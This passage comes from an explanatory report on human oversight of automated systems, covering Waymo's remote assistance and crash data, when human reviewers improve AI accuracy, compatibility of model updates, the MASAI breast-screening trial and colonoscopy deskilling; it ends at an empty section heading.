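Better software may not solve this problem. In its Tempe report, the NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors over a given distance and its driver catches 95 per cent of them, missing an average of 0.5. An update halves the errors to five, but the driver relaxes and catches only 85 per cent, missing an average of 0.75. These numbers are invented, and a larger improvement could easily outweigh the loss of attention. But because an update could make drivers less attentive, a carmaker has to test it with drivers as well as count the software's errors.

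### Asking a remote worker for help

Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, gave up on having a person take over in difficult moments. Elish reports that the company decided it could not reasonably solve this handoff problem. Waymo's taxis drive without a person watching each journey.

Driverless taxis still sometimes need human help. For instance, if traffic cones make it unclear which lane is open, a Waymo car can send its camera views and a question to a remote assistant, who can answer or suggest a path. The car still controls its own steering and brakes and does not have to follow the suggestion. The assistant is not responsible for braking for pedestrians, and a delay in the video link would make it unsafe to rely on them for that.

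US senators questioned Waymo about these workers at a hearing in February 2026. The company's safety chief told them that the assistants provide guidance but do not drive the cars, and that some work in the Philippines. The senators' concerns included whether people in another country could respond quickly and securely. Those concerns matter less if the car can stop safely while it waits, but a taxi that stops in a junction may block an ambulance.

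Waiting can also become a problem when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant for confirmation. Waymo said that a surge in requests caused delays and that its taxis added to the congestion. A company can employ few assistants if its cars ask for help at different times, but it may have too few when a power cut makes many cars ask at once.

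### Waymo's crash record

In July 2026, IIHS published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It reports a crash rate 68 per cent lower for the Waymo cars. Because Waymo did not write the comparison, it is a useful check on the company's own peer-reviewed analyses.

Carrier Management (2026) explains how the researchers reached that figure. Companies report even very minor collisions involving automated vehicles, but human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. The researchers read 736 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that only 22 per cent described crashes that a human driver would probably have reported. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same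 places and years.

The resulting rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. With only 64 Waymo crashes, chance could have affected the result. Assuming the human rate is exact and crashes are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 60 to 76 per cent. This interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in deciding which crashes people would have reported.

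| Comparison with human drivers | Waymo's rate |
|---|---:|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving a single vehicle | 85% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle running into the back | 40% lower |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. It suggests inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the difference. If people in San Francisco report fewer of their crashes, the human crash rate there will look too low and Waymo's advantage too small.

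Elish noticed that other drivers often ran into the back of Google's test cars between 2015 and 2017. The company blamed those drivers, but she suspected that the cars might have been behaving in ways people did not expect. If so, other road users had become the moral crumple zone. Waymo's lower rate of being hit from behind suggests that such misunderstandings no longer cause an unusual number of crashes, though it doesn't show who was responsible for the remaining ones.

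Fifty million miles is too few to compare death rates reliably. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so the expected number over 50 million miles is less than one. The human benchmark also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and an alert driver would be harder to beat. The study averages results over more than three years, during which the software changed, so it cannot show whether each update made the cars safer.

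Investigators still have to work out what these cars did in serious incidents. In January 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. NTSB opened its own investigation, with Waymo and the Santa Monica police as parties. IIHS has criticised how the federal government monitors automated vehicles and wants better data on crashes and mileage. Its researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because they lacked mileage for the other companies.

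### Judgement without constant watching

A remote assistant is better placed to make a decision than Vasquez was. They don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, they know that the car needs help when a question arrives, and the car can usually wait for the answer. But because they get involved only after the car sends a question, they have no chance to notice a failure that the car has not detected.

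In the Tempe crash, Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg several times, but it was not designed to request help when that happened. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. That was too late for a remote assistant to help, but an attentive person in the driver's seat could have braked earlier. Removing the driver therefore makes sense only if the car can detect and handle urgent dangers by itself, as Waymo's crash record suggests its cars usually can.

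It is less clear that remote assistants make better decisions. They see the road through cameras and have missed the minutes before the car's question. Bainbridge's plant operators used to spend such minutes getting a feel for the process. The wording of the question may also direct the assistants' attention to the wrong thing. Waymo's crash rates measure the cars and the assistants together, so they can't show whether the assistants decide better. A direct test would count requests, wrong answers and the times the car followed a wrong answer.

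Such a test would need repeating after major updates. Assistants who serve a whole fleet may see more strange situations in a week than a private driver sees in years, which should build skill. But if Waymo's software learns to handle the more common of these situations, the assistants will get fewer questions and less practice, and a larger share of the questions will be difficult.

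## Experiments on AI advice and on updates to the adviser

Waymo's remote assistants advise a car that does the driving, whereas an AI adviser suggests an answer, such as a diagnosis or a credit rating, to a person who decides whether to follow it. The person makes every decision, so they formally have full control. Researchers can measure how well people use that control by testing them on cases whose right answers are already known.

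### When an overseer improves accuracy

Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones by overriding them. A final answer is right if the system was right and the person left it alone, or if the system was wrong and the person corrected it:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

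The person helps only if this is greater than *a*, which simplifies to:

(1 − *a*)*r* > *af*

In other words, the person has to correct more answers than they spoil. This gets harder as the system improves, because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Take someone who corrects half of the errors (*r* = 0.5) and spoils one right answer in twenty (*f* = 0.05). Over 1,000 cases, the results are:

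| System's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 99% | 5 | 49.5 | 94.55% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row, but improves results only when the system is right less than about 91 per cent of the time, and makes them worse above that. To improve on a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200.

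*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical hospital where the AI is right in 90 per cent of cases and the doctors in 80 per cent. If the doctors replaced every AI diagnosis with their own, accuracy would fall to 80 per cent. They can improve on the AI only by choosing well when to override it. A doctor who corrects half of the AI's errors will still lower overall accuracy if they also spoil more than one in 18 of its correct diagnoses. That is a demanding standard for someone who gets one in five diagnoses wrong when working alone.

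In practice, *r* and *f* change with the person's trust in the system. Someone who accepts everything has an *r* and an *f* of zero, so their review changes nothing. Radiologists have followed wrong suggestions from an AI, and recruiters in one experiment read applications less carefully when their AI was better. An organisation can estimate *r* by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many its reviewers catch, a check that Margondai and colleagues recommend. It also has to count how often the reviewers override correct answers, or it will reward them for overriding too much.

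The formula gives all errors equal weight, though they are seldom equally harmful. In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer changes about ten right answers to wrong ones for each error they correct. That could still be worthwhile if the corrected error is a fatal drug dose and the new errors lead to unnecessary calls to the pharmacy.

It also assumes that the cases stay the same. If an unfamiliar group of patients cut the system's accuracy from 99 to 80 per cent, the reviewer who had been lowering accuracy by more than four points would start raising it by six. Keeping that reviewer is insurance against such a change, and its value depends on how often these changes happen and how soon anyone would notice them without the reviewer.

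Aside from accuracy, a patient may want a person involved who can explain a decision, listen to an objection and answer for the result. But In-Mind warns that people may trust a system more because a doctor approves its output, even if the doctor can't explain the output or has no authority to change it.

### What pooled experiments show

The main synthesis of experiments on older systems is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

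Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Both analyses express results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
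| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss was larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that generative AI has made matters worse. The 2026 result does suggest that the pattern isn't limited to the simple classifiers that, as Margondai and colleagues point out, made up most of the earlier evidence.

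Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons behind the 2026 result included the AI working alone, so the rest could not show whether the person improved on the AI alone. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI agent from a different model family largely agreed with the original agents, but both could have made the same mistakes.

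The averages also conceal a difference that matters more for oversight. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both partners when people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design and the same AI accuracy for two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
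|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference must come from how many of its errors people corrected and how many of its correct answers they spoiled. To get from 73 to 90 per cent on the birds, people had to correct at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any correct answers. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled more answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, which fits the bird results well.

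When an AI outperformed the staff using it, giving staff the final say tended to lower accuracy. Organisations often adopt an AI because it outperforms their staff, so this finding is a problem for the argument that AI frees people to exercise judgement. In a 2024 experiment that Margondai and colleagues summarise, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians apparently made too little use of good advice. GPT-4 is now an old model, and physicians would have less room to improve on a better one.

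The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = +0.19). The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI both did the whole job, and the person then had to choose between two answers.

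Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but this comparison was exploratory, and the difference may be due to other features of the studies that included explanations.

### An update that moves the errors

The formula treats the rate at which reviewers correct errors as fixed, but an update to the AI can lower that rate by shifting the errors to cases people have not learned to check.

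Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients.

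Suppose she sees 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 errors, all among younger patients, whom she checks carefully. She catches 40 of the errors, so 10 get through. The new version makes 20 errors, but they are all among elderly patients, whom she no longer checks, so all 20 get through. The AI's accuracy has risen from 95 to 98 per cent, but the accuracy of the doctor and the AI together has fallen from 99 to 98 per cent. In the formula, *r* has dropped from 0.8 to zero.

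Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of change with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

In the example, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so the score is 0.98. The score is high even though the update doubled the number of errors that got through, because new errors count the same whether or not anyone is looking for them. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a stricter test. An update is locally compatible with a user if it introduces no errors in the cases where that user trusts the system. A developer with thousands of users can't easily apply this test, because each user trusts the system in different cases.

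### Testing the effect on people

To test the idea, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which paid workers inspected objects with an AI called Marvin. For each object, players could accept Marvin's verdict or use a "compute" option that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right verdict and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so players couldn't get better at inspecting objects themselves, only at recognising when Marvin was wrong, for instance whenever an object was both blue and square.

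Marvin was initially right 80 per cent of the time. A player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average, while one who knew exactly when Marvin erred would earn 3.2 cents an object. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. The first player would then earn an average of 1 cent an object and the second 3.4 cents. Knowing exactly when Marvin erred was therefore worth far more than the five-point improvement in accuracy.

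For some players, the update only narrowed the range of Marvin's errors, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. These players did better than they would have without the update. For others, the updated Marvin made errors on different kinds of object. These players did worse than with the old, less accurate Marvin because they had to relearn which objects it got wrong.

The players' earnings stabilised again after the disruption, so the loss was temporary. But they found out after every object whether they had been right. The doctor in the example would have to wait weeks to learn whether a patient came back, and might see few of the elderly patients for whom the new version was wrong. If updates keep arriving before she has learned the system's errors, she may never learn them.

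The game also made overriding unusually safe, since "compute" was always right. Real experts make mistakes when they override, but their knowledge of the task can help them spot an unfamiliar error. The experiment is good evidence that a more accurate adviser can make a team perform worse, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in a hospital.

### Training a more compatible update

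Developers usually train a new version to make fewer errors overall, without considering which cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Accuracy improved in every case, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also got right, was between 0.40 and 0.76. The increase from 200 examples to 5,000 is large, so an ordinary update may be less disruptive.

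Their remedy is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right

If the developer sets *λ* to 1, an error on a case that the old version handled correctly counts twice. Raising *λ* makes the update more compatible. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point further gains reduced accuracy much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user, and reports gains that varied widely between users.

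The same problem occurs with language models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. Researchers call this change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) counted negative flips in models they had adapted to particular tasks. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 left accuracy almost unchanged at about 73 per cent, but 10 per cent of all the questions went from right to wrong, and about as many went the other way. Llama 2 therefore got wrong about one in seven of the questions that Llama 1 had answered correctly, which gives a compatibility score of 0.86.

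Echterhoff and colleagues then trained a small add-on for the new model. During training, they kept the model close to the new version when its prediction was right and moved it towards the old one when it was wrong. This cut the negative flips in the Llama update by 40 per cent and raised accuracy to nearly 80 per cent. The method helped much less when the old model was far weaker than the new one. On a set of school maths problems, for example, it barely reduced the flips in one such update and lowered accuracy by three points.

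The researchers also argue that when a new version can't correct the old version's mistakes, it should repeat them, because users may have learned to work around them. This makes sense for users who know those mistakes well, but it doesn't benefit new users. The method could also carry the old model's biases into the new one, a risk the researchers acknowledge but did not test.

It would help if people could tell which answers an update had broken. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in six updates to fairly small models with public weights. They measured how often a sign ranks a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than a randomly chosen intact one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

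On a hard multiple-choice test, the new model's low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, but only among questions that the old model had answered correctly, and in use nobody knows which those are. Across all the questions, the score fell to about 0.6. The new errors also did not reliably appear where the old model had low confidence. For programming tasks, the old model's confidence scored between 0.44 and 0.70 in the five main updates. A user who checks only the kinds of question on which the old version had low confidence could therefore miss many of the new version's errors.

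Both language-model papers show that updates still change where a model errs, which was the condition for harm in Bansal's game. Neither involved users, so they don't show how much worse people's decisions become. Someone who uses a chatbot for many different questions may never have learned where it errs, so an update would make little of their knowledge out of date.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

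An AI system's suggestion can influence how a person looks at a case. One way to reduce this is to make them record their own answer before they see the system's.

In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people changed an ingredient to make a meal lower in carbohydrate. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Overall, people were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

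In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice, shown either from the start or only after they had given a first answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. They also found the advice less useful, but took no longer to do the task.

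So deciding before seeing the advice can raise both *r* and *f*. In an invented example, it raises the share of errors corrected from 50 to 70 per cent and the share of right answers changed to wrong ones from 5 to 8 per cent. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy after review rises from 86 to 87.6 per cent. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy falls from 90.5 to 89.8 per cent. Deciding first is therefore more promising with weak advisers than with strong ones, unless people can learn to change their minds when the advice is good.

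Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is useful after an update, because people still examine cases they would otherwise have accepted without checking. The doctor in Bansal's example would have looked at her elderly patients again. Deciding first also keeps people in practice and leaves a record of what they would have decided alone. However, the system no longer takes over any of the work, so it doesn't free people to concentrate on difficult cases.

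### Passing on the uncertain cases

A system can save more work by deciding the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. The person decides those cases without seeing a suggestion, so they no longer have to judge when to override one.

In the hospital example, the AI is right in 90 per cent of cases and the doctors in 80 per cent. Suppose the AI passes the doctors the 200 cases out of 1,000 that it is least sure of, and would have got only 120 of those right itself. The doctors get 160 of them right, and the AI gets 780 of the other 800 right. Together they get 940 right, more than either would alone, and the doctors handle only a fifth of the cases.

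This depends on the AI's confidence predicting its errors well. If it doesn't predict them at all, the AI would have got 180 of the 200 cases right, and handing them to the doctors lowers the total to 880. This also assumes that doctors are as accurate on these cases as on any others. Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for doctors, although in this example the doctors would only have to get more than 60 per cent right to help.

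Experiments give some support for dividing work in advance, but few test deferral itself. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. In those three, the combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better than those without. They caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

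The confidence that language models state is often a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which models gave confidence ratings of 80 to 100 per cent whether or not they were right. Developers can instead use the probabilities that a model calculates for its possible answers, but after each update they have to check that these probabilities still separate good answers from bad ones.

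Sheng and Lu tried a version of deferral in which the old model took the place of the person. They sent the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to it, hoping to recover answers that the update had broken. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three answers on a test of 164 programming problems. In the other two, going back to the old model did not clearly recover more right answers than it lost. A human reviewer also has to recover more right answers than they lose. Sheng and Lu chose the warning sign for each update after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand might do worse.

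Deferral does not catch the errors that the AI makes with confidence. In the hospital example, the AI makes errors in 20 of the 800 cases it keeps, and no doctor sees them. An update could double that number without sending the doctors any more cases. To notice the increase, the hospital would have to check some of the confident cases. A random sample of 40 would contain one error on average before the update and two after it, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

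## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

A Swedish breast-screening trial tested a more cautious arrangement than deferral. At least one radiologist read every image, and software selected which images also needed a second reader. The trial is the strongest evidence in medicine that AI can free experts' attention. The main evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from four Polish clinics. After doctors there began using AI in some colonoscopies, they found fewer precancerous growths in those they performed without it.

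The software in both studies was locked. In Sweden, the amount of human reading adapted instead, with each image getting one or two readers depending on its risk score. The Polish clinics switched their software on or off according to the date, so the doctors' job changed from day to day regardless of the patient.

### One reader or two

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each one, which takes a lot of work for the few cancers they find. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the job as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, at a time when programmes are short of radiologists.

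The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could take over much of the second reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 opted out of the trial. After radiographers had taken the X-rays, a computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists.

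In the AI-supported group, an examination went through these steps:

1. A program called Transpara gave it a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was 9 or lower, and two read it if the score was 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but was supposed to read the images first and only then turn on the program's marks. These highlighted suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more.
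4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for further tests, or referred a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The program also flagged the examinations with the highest risk, which were meant to be the top 1 per cent. Radiologists had instructions to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The program's makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. In practice, 7.2 per cent scored 10 and had two readers, as did the 0.7 per cent that got no score and went through standard reading. The remaining women, about 92 per cent, had one reader instead of two. People had fixed the threshold in advance. The software could remove the second reader, but a person still read every examination, and the software could not clear or recall anyone by itself.

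### What the radiologists found

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers (margin of error 9 to 51 per cent). They recalled 83 more women, but 76 of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, so false positives barely increased.

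Finding more cancers can lead to harmful treatment of some that would never have caused harm themselves. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind screening is supposed to catch early. Radiologists also found 23 more in situ cancers with AI, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Each group had only three low-grade ductal cancers, the in situ kind that most often leads to unnecessary treatment. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31 against 40), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

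MASAI took place in one region with one program, one make of X-ray machine and a low recall rate. Non-randomised studies elsewhere found results in the same direction. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cites two in which cancer detection rose by 17 and 18 per cent.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

The trial mainly tested whether screening would miss more cancers if a reader were removed. Some of those cancers would be found later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

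There were 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The margin of error runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that standard. The result supports removing the second reader from most examinations, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

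The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Most of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms. If AI is finding cancers early, women screened with it should have fewer advanced cancers in later rounds. Hernström and colleagues hope to see this in longer follow-up.

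Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Most of that rise came from radiologists finding more cancers at screening rather than from a drop in interval cancers, which appear between screenings. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4 per cent.

Because the model was locked, the MASAI results all come from one version, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a later one, 2.1, on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent with version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. A clinic that updates would probably have two readers for more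 of the cancers, but the MASAI results don't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

### What happened to the time

Hernström and colleagues expect the saving in readings to give radiologists more time for complex work with patients. However, according to the first MASAI report (2023), quoted by Springer Medicine, the researchers did not measure the time saved but estimated it by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. On that basis, AI had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work by the time of the report.

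At the same speed, the 48,444 readings avoided over the whole trial would have taken about 970 hours. Sixteen radiologists shared the work for 20 months, so each saved an average of about three hours a month, or would have saved six if every woman had been in the AI-supported group. That is useful in a service that can't fill its posts, but it wouldn't change a radiologist's working week much. The estimate may be too high, since most of the avoided readings were of low-risk images, which radiologists may be able to read faster than average.

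A hospital could use the hours saved by AI for biopsies and conversations with patients, invite more women for screening, or employ fewer radiologists. MASAI provides good evidence that AI saved work, but it doesn't show that anyone used the time for judgement.

The evidence is better on how radiologists used their judgement during the readings. The program flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women except the obvious false alarms. They recalled only 39 per cent, overruling about 400 of the program's strongest warnings. If they had recalled all of these women, false positives would have risen by about half.

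### When the suggestion is wrong

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

Radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers and 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

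These figures compare radiologists' accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions, without an unaided baseline. If correct suggestions raised accuracy, unaided radiologists would have scored below 80 per cent, and wrong suggestions did less harm than the drop implies. The harm would still be large for the inexperienced readers unless they were very poor at the task unaided.

Later experiments suggest that the problem is real but that experience may protect people better than it did here. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging sections of artery), once with AI and once without. In some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as normal without AI and only 23 per cent with it. The rate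 fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and did not change among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment is too small to show how much experience helps.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, so a warning alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent such errors.

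*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their opinion of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The same output can therefore lead people to re-examine a mammogram or to feel that they don't need to.

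### How both results can be true

The MASAI trial measured the combined effect of a real program's good and bad advice. Dratsch's experiment measured the effect of bad advice separately. A program that badly misleads people when it is wrong can still improve their results overall if it is right often enough.

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that radiologists working without AI would be right 70 per cent of the time. If correct advice raises this to 80 per cent and wrong advice lowers it to 20, each wrong suggestion does five times as much harm as a correct one does good. Radiologists would still do better with the AI than without it if more than five in six of its suggestions were correct.

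MASAI's procedure also gave radiologists some protection against being swayed by the program. They were supposed to look at the images before turning on its marks, which is close to making them decide before they see the advice. In the highest-risk group, two radiologists read each mammogram and took it to a consensus meeting if they were unsure, which gave them more chances to catch a false alarm.

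There was less protection against false reassurance. By design, radiologists saw the risk score before they started. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", because it should make radiologists more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more alert to cancer in high-risk ones. But if the program gives a low score to a woman who has cancer, the same bias makes radiologists less likely to recall her, and only one person reads her images. In the comparison of Transpara versions, about 55 per cent of interval cancers had a score below 10, although some of these may not have been visible on the mammogram.

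Researchers can't tell from the total number of cancers how often a low score misled a radiologist. They would have to review the images of women with interval cancers, or plant images of known cancers with falsely low scores among the examinations.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and checks the lining for polyps while drawing the camera out. The doctor looks especially for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer unless they are removed. AI for colonoscopy marks suspected polyps on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

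In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began a trial of AI software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Using past records, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic to allow for doctors getting used to the software.

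| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference to the result. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for an average of nearly 28 years. Detection fell at all four clinics, and only four of the doctors improved.

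The bottom row of the table is at least as important, because doctors using AI found adenomas no more often than they had before the clinics introduced it, and possibly less often. AI appears to have helped only if we look at the later months alone, when doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies with it and 22.4 per cent without. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the paper to indicate that AI "still spots more cancers overall", which these figures don't support.

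A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of AI for colonoscopy found that AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in such trials may also have become less careful on the procedures without AI, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

This objection could apply to MASAI too, because the same radiologists read both groups' images, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that they detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it among the first 80,033 women. Together with the final totals, these rates imply roughly 7.2 with AI and 4.5 without it among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the rate with AI rose because radiologists were learning to use the program and trusting it more. The fall in the standard group is based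 on only about 60 cancers and could easily be chance. Ruling out an effect of AI on the standard readings would require comparing them with the same radiologists' results from before the trial.

### Other explanations for the fall

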